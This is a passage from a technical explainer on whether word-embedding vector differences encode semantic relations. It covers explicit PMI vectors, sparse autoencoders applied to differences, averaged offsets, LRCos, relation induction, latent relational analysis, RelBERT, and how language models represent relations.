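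For example, we can use the invented vectors for *man* and *woman* from the first section, along with a context vector for *she*. Let $C$ replace each word vector $(x, y)$ with $(x + y, y)$. Each context vector $(x, y)$ then becomes $(x, y - x)$.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |
| woman | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| she, as a context | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Dot product of *man* and *she* | 5 | 5 |
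| Dot product of *woman* and *she* | 7 | 7 |
| Offset from *man* to *woman* | (2, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Cosine of *man* and *woman* | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The first number in the offset has gone from 2 to 0, and the cosine has changed too, although the two embeddings make identical predictions. Carrington and colleagues prove that the only transformations that preserve all cosines are rotations, reflections and scaling by a single factor. Even a rotation can mix up the coordinates while leaving every cosine the same.

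*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) shows that in an embedding with $K$ dimensions, we can replace $K$ linearly independent vectors from one of the two matrices with any other $K$ linearly independent vectors, then adjust all the remaining vectors to keep the same predictions. For example, with 300 dimensions, we could give each of 300 words its own axis, with the vector for *banana* lying along the first.

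Equal offsets stay equal after the transformation, because $C$ changes both in the same way. The dot product of an offset with a context vector also stays the same. In the example, the offset from *man* to *woman* has a dot product of 2 with *she* both before and after. We can therefore interpret an offset by comparing it with other vectors from the same embedding.

We can also remove the freedom by adding rules. Carrington and colleagues get a unique solution by requiring the coordinates to be uncorrelated, in a certain sense, and sorting them by strength. But a unique coordinate isn't necessarily meaningful. Karkada and colleagues, for example, could see no theme in the hundredth direction of their embedding.

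### Context words as coordinates

The most direct way to get named coordinates is to leave the vectors uncompressed. Levy and Goldberg built explicit vectors, which have one coordinate for each context word in each of four positions, up to two words before or after. Each coordinate holds the PMI between the word and that context, with negative values set to zero. Each vector had about 758,000 coordinates, most of them zero. The vector for *king* had 51,409 non-zero coordinates, and the three largest were for parts of monarchs' names, such as *Tut* immediately after *king*.

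To see which contexts represent an aspect of meaning, they took two words that share it, multiplied their vectors coordinate by coordinate, and listed the contexts with the highest values.

| Words | Shared aspect | Some of the top contexts |
|---|---|---|
| woman, queen | Female | *Estrid*, *Ketevan* or *Adeliza* just after |
| queen, king | Royalty | *uncrowned* or *majesty* just before |
| yen, ruble | Currency | *devalue* two words before, *banknote* just after |
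| Berlin, Canberra | Capital | *embassy* two words before, *hotshots* just before |
| sweetest, tallest | Superlative | *world's* or *Asia's* just before |

Rare names rank highly because PMI gives rare words higher scores. When Levy and Goldberg sorted the contexts shared by *woman* and *queen* by frequency instead, they found *she*, *her* and many common women's names.

These lists help to explain analogies because the usual test adds similarities. *Queen* gets part of its score from its similarity to *woman*, and the first row shows which contexts contribute most to that similarity. But the lists come from multiplying two words' vectors, so they show what the words have in common, which subtraction largely removes. To read the offset itself, we would subtract the two explicit vectors and sort the differences, which would give a list of log ratios like the one for *man* and *king* in the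 second section.

Setting negative PMI to zero distorts that list. In the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, PMI with *prince* rose by 1.10 both from *man* to *king* (−0.29 to 0.81) and from *woman* to *queen* (−1.39 to −0.29). With negative values set to zero, the first rise becomes 0.81 and the second disappears, so two offsets that matched exactly now differ.

This may be one reason explicit vectors did so badly when Levy and Goldberg searched by direction alone. Their accuracy on Google's analogy questions was only 0.75%, compared with 14.5% for word2vec. With the formula that multiplies similarities, accuracy was 68.2% for explicit vectors and 66.7% for word2vec. The context counts therefore contain the information needed for analogies, even if the difference between two explicit vectors is a poor guide to it.

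Some relations also produce more readable differences than others. Levy and Goldberg note that a few common words distinguish *walk*, which follows *will*, from *walking*, which follows forms of *be*. Differences in meaning are spread over many more contexts, so a reader has to work out the common theme. The list for capitals, for example, contains both *embassy* and *hotshots*, and the reader has to know to ignore *hotshots*.

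### Attributes that distinguish two words

A list of attributes might be shorter and more readable than a list of contexts. Krebs, Lenci and Paperno (2018) used *SemEval-2018 Task 10*, a competition between research teams' systems, to test whether programs could recognise such attributes. Each question gave two words and an attribute, and the system had to decide whether the attribute distinguished the first word from the second. For example, *urine* distinguishes *kidney* from *bone*. The best system had an F-score of 0.75, compared with about 0.90 for people.

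With embeddings, the obvious approach is to compare the attribute's similarity to each word:

$$v_{\text{urine}} \cdot v_{\text{kidney}} - v_{\text{urine}} \cdot v_{\text{bone}} = v_{\text{urine}} \cdot (v_{\text{kidney}} - v_{\text{bone}}).$$

This tests the offset, using the attribute's own vector as the named direction. The teams could also use dictionaries and databases, so 0.75 isn't a score for offsets alone. Each question also supplied the attribute and needed only a yes or no answer, which is easier than working out the attribute from the offset.

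A large difference in similarity doesn't always mean that one word has the attribute and the other lacks it. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, distinguishes two ways an embedding can represent an attribute. An exact readout is a weighted sum of a word's coordinates, plus a constant, that equals 1 for every word with the attribute and 0 for every other word. Linear separability requires only that some weighted sum be above a threshold for every word with the attribute and below it for every other word. In GloVe and word2vec, most of the attributes and categories Quigley tested were separable, but none had an exact readout.

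With an exact readout, an offset would score 1 if only the second word has the attribute, −1 if only the first does, and 0 otherwise. If the attribute is only separable, the offset's score may not show whether the two words differ in it. Suppose the threshold for "has wings" is 1, and *dog* scores 0.9, *penguin* 1.2 and *sparrow* 3.0. The offset from *dog* to *penguin* then scores only 0.3, although only the penguin has wings, while the offset from *penguin* to *sparrow* scores 1.8, although both do. To apply the threshold, we need the score of at least one of the words, which can't be recovered from the offset alone.

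Separability is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In a space with 300 dimensions, a linear score can separate almost any 301 words into any two groups, even groups chosen by coin toss. It matters more whether the same score works for new words, which Quigley treats as a separate question.

The lack of exact readouts doesn't seem to be a fundamental limitation of embeddings. Quigley retrained the vectors to give a fixed set of attributes exact readouts, keeping the original number of dimensions. The retrained vectors kept 98% to 99% of the original variation for attributes people had listed, and 80% to 83% for WordNet categories. But this training used the correct answers for every word.

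Even a perfect list of attributes wouldn't be enough to identify the relation. A cat is older and larger than a kitten, but we can't infer from this that a kitten is the young of a cat, because a horse is also older and larger than a puppy.

### How much of an offset is topic?

Attributes and contexts both tend to reflect the subject matter of the two words. In *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2014) found that the offsets between categories and their members in Chinese embeddings varied with subject matter. The offset between *carpenter* and *labourer* was similar to the one between *clown* and *actor*, but not to the one between *goldfish* and *fish*. Grouping the offsets by similarity separated pairs about animals from pairs about occupations, so they used a different transformation for each group instead of one offset for the whole relation.

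Subtracting the embedding of "fish" from that of "goldfish" leaves an offset that still contains information about topic, because ponds and bowls distinguish a goldfish from fish in general. The same happens with "carpenter" and "labourer", where the distinguishing topics are wood and tools.

The relation might account for only a small part of an offset, as an invented example shows. Suppose all category offsets share the part (1, 0, 0), which represents the relation, while animal pairs add (0, 2, 0) and occupation pairs add (0, 0, 2). An animal pair then has the offset (1, 2, 0) and an occupation pair has (1, 0, 2). Two animal pairs have a cosine of 1, but an animal pair and an occupation pair have a cosine of only 0.2. In both offsets the topic part is twice as large as the shared part, so it would come first in a list ordered by size.

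### Encoding a difference is not subtracting two encodings

Contexts and attributes require someone to choose the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from data. This network rewrites a vector $x$ as a code $f(x)$, a list of mostly zero amounts, and then rebuilds the vector from the code:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

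Each entry in the code is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. In standard designs, the function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Researchers mostly train these networks on activations, the internal vectors a language model computes as it processes text. They then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

We might try to read an offset by putting it through such an encoder. But the encoder learned from whole vectors, and its answer for a difference isn't the difference between its answers. Consider one feature with a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b = 1$, where $x$ is the first word and $y$ the second:

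| $w \cdot x$ | $w \cdot y$ | Encode both, then subtract | Subtract, then encode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 − 3 = 3 | max(0, 3 + 1) = 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 − 5 = 0 | max(0, 0 + 1) = 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 − 6 = −3 | max(0, −3 + 1) = 0 |

In the second row, the encoder returns a difference where there is none, because the bias cancels only if we encode both vectors before subtracting. In the third row, the feature has become weaker, so the correct amount is negative, but the encoder can't return a negative number and returns zero instead. Offsets often need negative amounts, because swapping the two words reverses the sign.

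Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found both problems in practice. A steering vector is a difference between activations that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The paper used one for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. For each of 340 questions, the researchers paired an answer that showed corrigibility with one that didn't. They averaged the differences between the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the two answers. They then used a published sparse autoencoder to encode this vector and, separately, a vector of zeros.

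| Feature | Amount for the steering vector | Amount for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

These four features were among the top five for both vectors, so the code mostly reflected the encoder's biases. In the case of feature 4888, ordinary activations all have a large negative component in its direction, whatever the text is about, and the encoder has learned a bias of 86.20 to cancel it. Subtracting two activations removes this component but not the bias, and making the steering vector longer doesn't bring the component back.

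The missing negative amounts were just as serious. Of the features active on either kind of answer, 51.2% were stronger on the answers without the behaviour. They should have had negative amounts in the difference, but the encoder gave them zero. Some also caused other features to appear in the code wrongly. For example, feature 14004 was active mainly on answers without the behaviour, and its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517. Moving away from feature 14004 therefore means moving towards feature 3517, so feature 3517 appeared in the code even though it was rarely active on either kind of answer.

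Mayne and colleagues suggested encoding the two activations separately and subtracting the codes, as in the third column of the invented example. This allows negative amounts and gives the encoder only the kind of vector it was trained on. But each encoding has its own error, and the difference between the codes contains both errors.

### Features with a sign

Subtracting codes can also split what may be a single change into two. If a feature can't be negative, an axis such as male and female needs two features, one for each end, so the difference between *man* and *woman* appears as both less male and more female. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that three common encoder designs (ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK) all have this restriction built in. TopK keeps the $k$ largest amounts, while the paper's alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ largest ignoring sign. Given 3, −5, 1 and 0.5 with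 $k = 2$, TopK keeps 3 and 1, and AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5.

Zhu and colleagues found a single AbsTopK feature that was positive for *man* and negative for *woman* in sentences that differed only in that word. They also report from tests on four language models that AbsTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than the other designs at most settings.

Later evidence on accuracy is mixed. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), switching from TopK to AbsTopK reduced the error by about 30% to 40% on artificial data, but increased it on activations from both a language model and a vision model. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict with the earlier result. Most widely used designs still have non-negative codes, according to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

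A signed code, which allows negative amounts, also solves only one of the two problems that Mayne and colleagues found. An encoder trained on whole activations is still unsuited to differences. For example, given a vector of zeros, AbsTopK still returns its $k$ largest biases.

### Training on differences

The more direct solution is to train the autoencoder on differences. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, using pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. In one of their examples, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in adjective, colour and texture but not in shape or object. Their encoder does not remove negative amounts. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each difference using as few changes as possible on average.

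A single offset can't settle which sum of directions is right, but a collection of offsets sometimes can. Suppose some pairs differ only in age, some only in size, and some in both, by amounts that vary freely. Compare the directions age and size with the directions age and growth, where growth makes something older and larger at once:

| What differs | Directions needed with age and size | Directions needed with age and growth |
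|---|---|---|
| Age only | 1 | 1 |
| Size only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The second set can represent a change in size alone only by combining some growth with a negative amount of age. The first set needs fewer directions overall, so training favors it. If every pair differed in both age and size, each set would need two directions for every pair, and the data would not favor either one.

Joshi and colleagues prove a general version of this. The autoencoder recovers the true directions, apart from their order and scale, if four conditions hold:

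- Activations are a linear function of the underlying concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the space has dimensions.
- The changes in the data are varied enough to cover every combination of directions.
- For any two concepts, some pairs change one without changing the other, and the amounts vary continuously.

The proof also sets the limit on the number of changes equal to the true average number, which nobody knows in advance. Recovery "apart from scale" leaves the sign undetermined too, so the method can find an age axis without showing which end is old, and someone still has to look at examples to name the axis.

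Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained a much smaller autoencoder, with 16 features, to split up the average difference between two sets of texts. In one experiment, they paired each activation from answers to medical research questions with the most similar activation from answers to general instructions, so that subtraction would remove what the two had in common. They trained the autoencoder on the resulting differences and left out the decoder's bias, so every rebuilt difference is a sum of the learned directions alone.

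The amounts in this design can't be negative. This is less limiting here than it would be for word pairs in either order, because every difference runs from the general set to the medical one. A concept that becomes weaker can be represented by a separate feature that points the opposite way.

For one layer of the model Qwen2.5-7B, the average medical difference split into cell signalling, treatment, research findings, and diseases. To check how consistent these parts were, Hiramatsu and colleagues added each part and the original difference separately to the model's activations while it answered 128 unrelated instructions. They had another language model describe the main new concept in each answer, then measured how similar the descriptions were. The average similarity was 0.329 for the parts and 0.205 for the original difference. Across two datasets, two models and two layers, the parts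 were more consistent in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, the original difference was already about one narrow subject.

These scores cover only the features that remained after language models filtered out irrelevant, inconsistent or repetitive ones. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences and found that it accounted for part of the improvement, but the autoencoder's features were still more consistent in most settings. The parts they found are mostly subjects and styles of writing, much like the topics Fu and colleagues found in category offsets.

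## What extra information makes the relation recoverable?

A relation is easier to recover with more word pairs that have it, or with sentences that contain both words of a pair. With more pairs, a program can separate what the pairs share from what is particular to each one, but it can't separate two relations that always occur together. A sentence can state the relation, as in "a kitten is a young cat", but many related words rarely appear in the same sentence. Language models trained to compare word pairs avoid this problem, and they do much better than offsets on relations of meaning.

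### Averaging the offsets of many pairs

Even people may not be able to identify a relation from one pair. Liu and colleagues give the example of *diary* and *person*, which could mean that a person writes a diary or that a diary is about a person. Adding the pair (*novel*, *novelist*) would suggest the first reading, and (*portrait*, *sitter*) the second.

More pairs also reduce noise. Suppose the offset of each pair $i$ is a shared vector $r$ plus a part $e_i$ that is particular to the pair. The average of $n$ offsets is then

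$$\bar o = r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

If the particular parts are independent, average to zero and have a typical length of $\sigma$, the sum on the right has a typical length of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For example, if $r$ has length 1 and $\sigma$ is 1.5, two offsets have a cosine of about 0.31, close to the average for inflections in word2vec. The typical length of the sum then falls from 1.5 with one pair to 0.75 with four, 0.3 with 25 and 0.15 with 100.

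However, averaging doesn't remove the noise in the pair we want to complete, which limits how much it can improve analogies. Even if we knew $r$ exactly, its cosine with a new pair's offset would be only about 0.55, because that offset also includes a part specific to the pair.

Averaging also keeps everything the example pairs share, whether or not it belongs to the relation. In the invented space where the first number is age and the second is size, suppose two pairs of young and adult animals have the offsets (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, −1). Their average is (2, 1, 0). The third number cancels, but size remains, and it would remain however many such pairs we averaged. A pair such as *pony* and *horse*, with an offset of (0, 1, 0), differs only in size. We can remove that direction from the average, which leaves (2, 0, 0), or age alone. With real embeddings, we would need several pairs like *pony*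 and *horse* to estimate the size direction, since each pair has its own noise.

### 3CosAvg and LRCos

In 2016, Drozd and colleagues tested two ways of using many pairs to solve analogies. The simpler one, 3CosAvg, adds the average offset to the third word. The other, LRCos, replaces the question "what is to France as Tokyo is to Japan?" with "which word belongs to the same class as Tokyo and is closest to France?" To learn the class, it trains a logistic regression, a classifier that outputs a probability. The second words of the example pairs serve as positive examples, and their first words and some random words serve as negative ones. The score of a candidate $x$ for the third word $b$ is

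$$P(x \text{ is in the class}) \times \cos(v_x, v_b).$$

The table shows accuracy on BATS with skip-gram embeddings. Each question came with 48 example pairs for the two methods that use them.

| Category | One offset | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Derivation | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Encyclopaedic facts | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Word meaning | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

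LRCos does best in every category, but its formula doesn't contain an offset. Its success shows that the embeddings hold more information about these relations than one offset reveals, without showing that the information is in the offset.

LRCos suits relations whose second words form a clear class, such as nouns ending in *-ness*. The synonyms in BATS include verbs, nouns and adjectives, so there is no such class to learn. LRCos can also choose the wrong word from the right class. For the form of *happen* that corresponds to *asks*, it returned *realizes* instead of *happens*. For Johnny Depp's occupation, it gave *screenwriter* a score of 0.36 and *actor* 0.35.

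Drozd and colleagues tested how many pairs the two methods need, using Russian noun cases. Accuracy stopped improving at about 50 pairs on average. This is roughly what we would expect for 3CosAvg, since averaging 50 pairs removes most of the noise that averaging can.

### Recognising new pairs

Completing an analogy is easier than deciding whether two words have a particular relation. Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert (2018), in *Relation Induction in Word Embeddings Revisited*, show that the average offset does badly at the second task. They averaged the offsets between capitals and their countries, added the result to the vector of the first word in various pairs, and measured the cosine between the sum and the second word's vector.

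| Pair | Cosine | Capital and country? |
|---|---|---|
| horse, horses | 0.84 | no |
| boy, girl | 0.79 | no |
| Madrid, Spain | 0.73 | yes |
| Spain, Madrid | 0.68 | no, reversed |
| Moscow, Russia | 0.63 | yes |
| Moscow, Germany | 0.59 | no |

*Horse* and *horses* score highest because they are so similar that adding the offset doesn't separate them. To prevent such errors, Bouraoui and colleagues' translation model also checks whether each word is of the right type. It scores a pair $(x, y)$ as

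$$\frac{f(x \mid \text{first words})}{f(x)} \cdot \frac{f(y \mid \text{second words})}{f(y)} \cdot \frac{f(y - x \mid \text{correct pairs})}{f(y - x \mid \text{shuffled pairs})}.$$

Each $f$ is a probability density, which measures how common vectors like a given one are in a group. For capitals and their countries, the first fraction is high if $x$ looks more like a capital than like an average word, and the second is high if $y$ looks like a country. The third compares how common the offset is among correct pairs with how common it is among randomly matched capitals and countries.

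Suppose that in one dimension the offsets of correct pairs average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while those of shuffled pairs average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. If both distributions are normal, the ratio of the correct-pair density to the shuffled-pair density is 4 at an offset of 4 and about 0.002 at an offset of 6. If the standard deviations were also equal, the ratio would always be 1, and the offset wouldn't help the model tell correct pairs from shuffled ones.

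To test the model, Bouraoui and colleagues mixed each correct pair with about five wrong ones, including its reversal and mismatched pairs from the same relation. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every wrong one. The results below are for word2vec embeddings trained on Google News.

| Method | Google pairs | BATS | Vylomova and colleagues' pairs |
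|---|---|---|---|
| Average offset | 0.615 | 0.424 | 0.273 |
| Linear classifier trained on offsets | 0.611 | 0.467 | 0.366 |
| Word types and similarity (adapted LRCos) | 0.713 | 0.614 | 0.545 |
| Word types and offset (translation model) | 0.890 | 0.773 | 0.635 |
| Regression model | 0.801 | 0.639 | 0.621 |

The adapted LRCos and the translation model check word types in the same way, so the difference between their scores shows what the offset adds. Replacing similarity with the offset raised the score from 0.58 to 0.96 for infinitives and past tenses, but only from 0.68 to 0.75 for capitals. This agrees with the earlier finding that offsets are much more similar among correct pairs than among mismatched pairs for inflections, but only slightly more similar for encyclopaedic facts.

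The regression model gives up the constant offset. It assumes only that a matrix $M$ and a vector $c$ lead from the first word to the second:

$$y \approx Mx + c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y - x \approx (M - I)\,x + c.$$

The offset can now vary with the first word. A constant offset is the special case in which $M$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged. Bouraoui and colleagues give the example of pairing wine with food in an earlier version, *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* (2017). Wines may vary in sweetness and acidity, and foods in how much they resemble meat or fish. A matrix can link acidity to fish even though the two directions are unrelated.

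Like TransR, the regression model has the drawback of many values to learn. Bouraoui and colleagues therefore compress the vectors of the first words to about half as many dimensions as there are example pairs, which discards information. On BATS, with 50 pairs per relation, the regression model did worse than the translation model. With 2,825 part-whole pairs it did better, at 0.83 compared with 0.67, but not when it had less than an eighth of the training data. The experiment held out pairs instead of words, so lexical memorisation may explain some of the advantage.

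All these scores would be lower if the methods had to search a whole vocabulary, where a relation such as capital-of may have only a few hundred correct pairs among tens of billions of wrong ones. When Bouraoui and colleagues added random pairs to the part-whole test, every method got worse, although their own models declined more slowly.

*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) measured how well linear encodings fit 40 relations in GloVe and two language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The fit was nearly perfect for inflection and derivation, but much worse for word meaning and encyclopaedic facts, especially where one word is related to several others. The fit was generally better in the language models than in GloVe.

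### Latent relational analysis

Word embeddings don't record what connects two words in a sentence. Peter Turney used this missing information in 2005, eight years before word2vec, in a method called latent relational analysis (LRA). *Neural Latent Relational Analysis to Capture Lexical Semantic Relations* describes how it works:

- The program takes a list of word pairs and collects the short phrases that connect the two words of each pair in a corpus, such as "is a young".
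- It generalises each phrase by replacing any of its words with wildcards. A phrase of three words gives eight patterns, from the exact phrase to three wildcards.
- It builds a table with a row for each pair and each reversed pair, and a column for each common pattern in each direction. The cells contain PMI values, with negative ones set to zero.
- It compresses each row into a short vector.

Some invented counts show why this helps with pairs that have several relations:

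| Pair | "X is a young Y" | "X is smaller than Y" |
|---|---|---|
| kitten, cat | 12 | 5 |
| pony, horse | 0 | 9 |

Each pair still has only one row, but the evidence for young-of and smaller-than is in separate columns, and a reader can see what each column means. Compression can mix the columns again, so the final vector is harder to read than the table.

*RelBERT* reports that LRA scored 56.4% on 374 SAT analogy questions, while offsets from fastText, a later embedding method that also uses parts of words, scored 47.1%. LRA also beat the general language models in the 2023 paper's main comparison, including GPT-3, which had no special training for the task.

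### Averaging the words around a pair

A program can average the embeddings of the words around a word pair instead of counting patterns. In *SeVeN*, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2018) take sentences in which the two words are at most ten positions apart. For each order of the two words, they separately average the embeddings of the words before, between and after them. With 300-dimensional embeddings, the six averages form a vector $z$ of 1,800 numbers.

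This vector also contains information about each word on its own. In "Buttered popcorn is commonly eaten at movie theatres", the words *eaten at* describe the relation between *popcorn* and *movie*, while *buttered* is only about popcorn. Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert therefore train an autoencoder that compresses $z$ into a short relation vector $r$ and rebuilds $z$ from $r$ and the embeddings of the two words:

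$$r = Az + b, \qquad z \approx B\,[x;\, r;\, y] + c.$$

The square brackets mean the three vectors are placed end to end. The word embeddings already represent popcorn and movies, so $r$ can mainly encode what links them.

Nearest neighbours show how relation vectors differ from offsets. For (*Gmail*, *email*), the nearest offsets all belonged to pairs ending in *email* or *emails*, such as (*Yahoo*, *email*). With ten-dimensional relation vectors, the neighbours included (*Firefox*, *browser*) and (*Helvetica*, *font*), where the first word is a well-known example of the second, as *Gmail* is of *email*. They also included poor matches, such as (*Carnap*, *semantics*).

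Sentences also help with ambiguous words. The offset between *heavy* and *metal* was close to those of pairs about metalwork, because that is the usual sense of *metal*. Sentences containing both words are often about music, and the nearest pairs in the uncompressed vectors were (*thrash*, *metal*) and (*glam*, *metal*).

These examples are encouraging, but Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert tested their vectors on word similarity and text classification, which don't measure how well the vectors identify relations. Results for related methods are less favourable. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2021) reports that RELATIVE, which also averages the embeddings of context words, answered 24.9% of the SAT questions correctly, compared with 48.9% for GloVe offsets. Pair2vec, which also learns from sentences containing both words,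 answered 33.7% correctly.

### Pairs that rarely occur together

A method that relies on sentences containing both words can't represent a pair that never appears together. SeVeN covers only pairs that occur together at least ten times, and LRA has nothing to count for a pair such as *handshake* and *cordiality* if they never share a sentence. Most words are rare, so many related pairs never share a sentence even in a very large corpus.

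Washio and Kato, who wrote *Neural Latent Relational Analysis*, deal with this by training a neural network to predict the patterns from the words' embeddings. The network turns a pair into the vector

$$h(x, y) = \mathrm{MLP}([x;\, y;\, y - x]),$$

where MLP is a multilayer perceptron, a standard network that can combine its inputs in non-linear ways. A second network reads a pattern word by word and turns it into a vector too. Training works as in word2vec, raising the dot product of a pair with the patterns that connect it and lowering it for random patterns. The network can then produce a vector for any two words. If it has learned what connects *nod* and *agreement*, it can apply this to *handshake* and *cordiality*.

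Washio and Kato tested the method on 69 relations. They ranked word pairs by how well they fit each relation and compared the rankings with people's ratings. The average rank correlation was 0.32 for GloVe offsets, about 0.25 for LRA and 0.36 for the neural version. Averaging the scores of offsets and the neural version gave 0.39, so each contains information the other lacks. The combination helped with causes and purposes, which are often expressed in typical phrases, and with attribute pairs such as *steel* and *strong*, where the phrases are more varied.

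When no sentence contains both words of a pair, though, the network can only estimate which patterns are likely. For the relation between an expression and what it expresses, it correctly scored *handshake* and *cordiality* (0.34) above *friendliness* and *wink* (0.26), but the gap was small. The second pair is in the wrong order, and people rated it a very poor example.

Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2019), in *Relational Word Embeddings*, store the information from sentences in a second vector for each word. For each of 974,250 word pairs that occur together at least 25 times in Wikipedia, they average the embeddings of the words found between the two. They then learn new word vectors $e_x$ and $e_y$ so that a network can predict this average from the sum $e_x + e_y$ and the position-by-position product $e_x \odot e_y$. Swapping the two words changes neither input, so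 the ordinary offset still has to supply the direction of the relation.

The table shows how accurately a linear classifier identified relations in two datasets when it received the fastText offset alone or with additions.

| Information given to the classifier | Vylomova and colleagues' pairs | BLESS |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 81.9% | 88.5% |
| Offset, with sum and product of ordinary vectors | 84.2% | 92.8% |
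| Offset, with sum and product of relational vectors | 85.3% | 94.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the sum and product, which restore information that subtraction discards. The sentences add only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. They also helped slightly when the classifier had to rate how strongly one word is a kind of another, in a test that shared no words with the training data. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.30 for the offset, 0.36 with ordinary vectors added, and 0.38 with relational ones.

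### RelBERT

A language model has learned from billions of sentences, so it can often relate two words that rarely appear together. Ushio and colleagues used this ability in RelBERT (2021). They insert the two words into a fixed template, such as one beginning "Today, I finally discovered the relation between", and give the completed text to RoBERTa. They then average the model's output vectors for the words in the template to get the relation vector.

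They then fine-tune the model so that pairs with the same relation get similar vectors. For a pair $a$, a pair $p$ with the same relation and a pair $n$ without it, training reduces

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \|x_a - x_p\| - \|x_a - x_n\| + \varepsilon\bigr),$$

where each $x$ is a relation vector. The loss is zero once the matching pair is closer than the other one by a margin of $\varepsilon$. The positive examples are the ten most typical pairs for each of 79 relations. The 2023 version uses a similar loss that compares each matching pair with many others at once.

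*RelBERT* compares the larger 2023 model with fastText offsets on the same multiple-choice questions. The program chooses the word pair whose vector is most similar to that of a given pair.

| Test | Chance | Offset | RelBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 20.0% | 47.1% | 73.3% |
| Google | 25.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| BATS, inflection and derivation | 25.0% | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| BATS, encyclopaedic facts | 25.0% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
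| BATS, word meaning | 25.0% | 34.0% | 72.4% |
| ConceptNet, everyday knowledge | 5.9% | 15.2% | 47.5% |
| T-REX, facts about named entities | 2.1% | 23.0% | 64.5% |
| Average of all nine tests | 15.8% | 45.1% | 65.0% |

RelBERT and offsets do about equally well on grammar and on the facts in BATS. RelBERT does much better on word meaning and on the more varied tests, where there is little regularity for the offset method to use.

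RelBERT had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the offsets, it was trained on labelled relations. But much of the information about relations in its vectors seems to come from the original language model. RelBERT did well on named entities and grammatical relations, although its training pairs included neither. Ushio and colleagues also retrained the 2021 model without any examples of categories and their members. Classifiers using its vectors still recognised this relation about as well as before, with F-scores between 1.5 points lower and 5 points higher on five datasets.

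RelBERT still produces one vector per pair, because it uses the same template whichever relation we have in mind. The pairs closest to (*duck*, *duckling*) include (*pig*, *piglet*), (*cat*, *kitten*) and (*bear*, *cub*). Each of these matches an adult with its young, but also a larger animal with a smaller one, so they don't show whether the model can separate the two relations.

A successor, *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026), takes function vectors from inside the language model. These vectors represent a task such as "give the opposite", and the paper fine-tunes them on word pairs. To test them, the researchers gave language models incomplete analogies, such as one starting with *tall* and *short*, and compared the models' internal activity for different pairs. The similarities matched people's judgements better with fine-tuned function vectors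 than with the original ones. The experiment compares versions of language models, so it doesn't show how much better they are than offsets.

Work by Cao and colleagues suggests that relations of meaning remain difficult to recognise, even with context. They trained classifiers to recognise WordNet relations from either ordinary word embeddings or vectors that language models produced for the words in context. On a controlled F-score, ordinary embeddings reached 0.12 for more general terms and 0.14 for wholes and their parts. The best language model, LLaMA, reached 0.25 and 0.27, and no model reached 0.30 for any of the relations.

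## Do large language models store relations as vector differences?

Large language models store some relations partly as vector differences, but a single difference between two words rarely identifies the relation. A prompt can specify the relation, which gives the model information that two word embeddings lack. Inside the model, simple vector arithmetic works for capitals and some grammatical relations but fails for many others. In a 2026 experiment, differences between water words and differences between temperatures formed similar patterns but pointed in almost unrelated directions.

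### What a prompt adds

Word2vec gives *kitten* the same vector wherever it occurs. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a new vector for each token at every layer. In models such as GPT and Llama, that vector depends on the token and on everything before it.

Compare the prompts "A kitten is the young of a" and "A kitten is smaller than a". The model reads from left to right, so *kitten* has the same vector in both. The vectors at the final word differ, because by then the model has read which relation the sentence is about. Let $s$ be the vector for *kitten* and $o$ the vector from which the model predicts the next word. There are now two differences:

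$$o_{\text{young}} - s \quad\text{and}\quad o_{\text{smaller}} - s.$$

The two vectors can differ even if the model predicts *cat* both times. Allen's objection that young-of and smaller-than must share one representation for this pair therefore doesn't apply to a model that has read the prompt. But the prompt gave the model the relation, so the model didn't have to work it out from the two words. Subtracting the vectors for *kitten* and *cat* from one layer still gives a single difference.

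### The linear representation hypothesis

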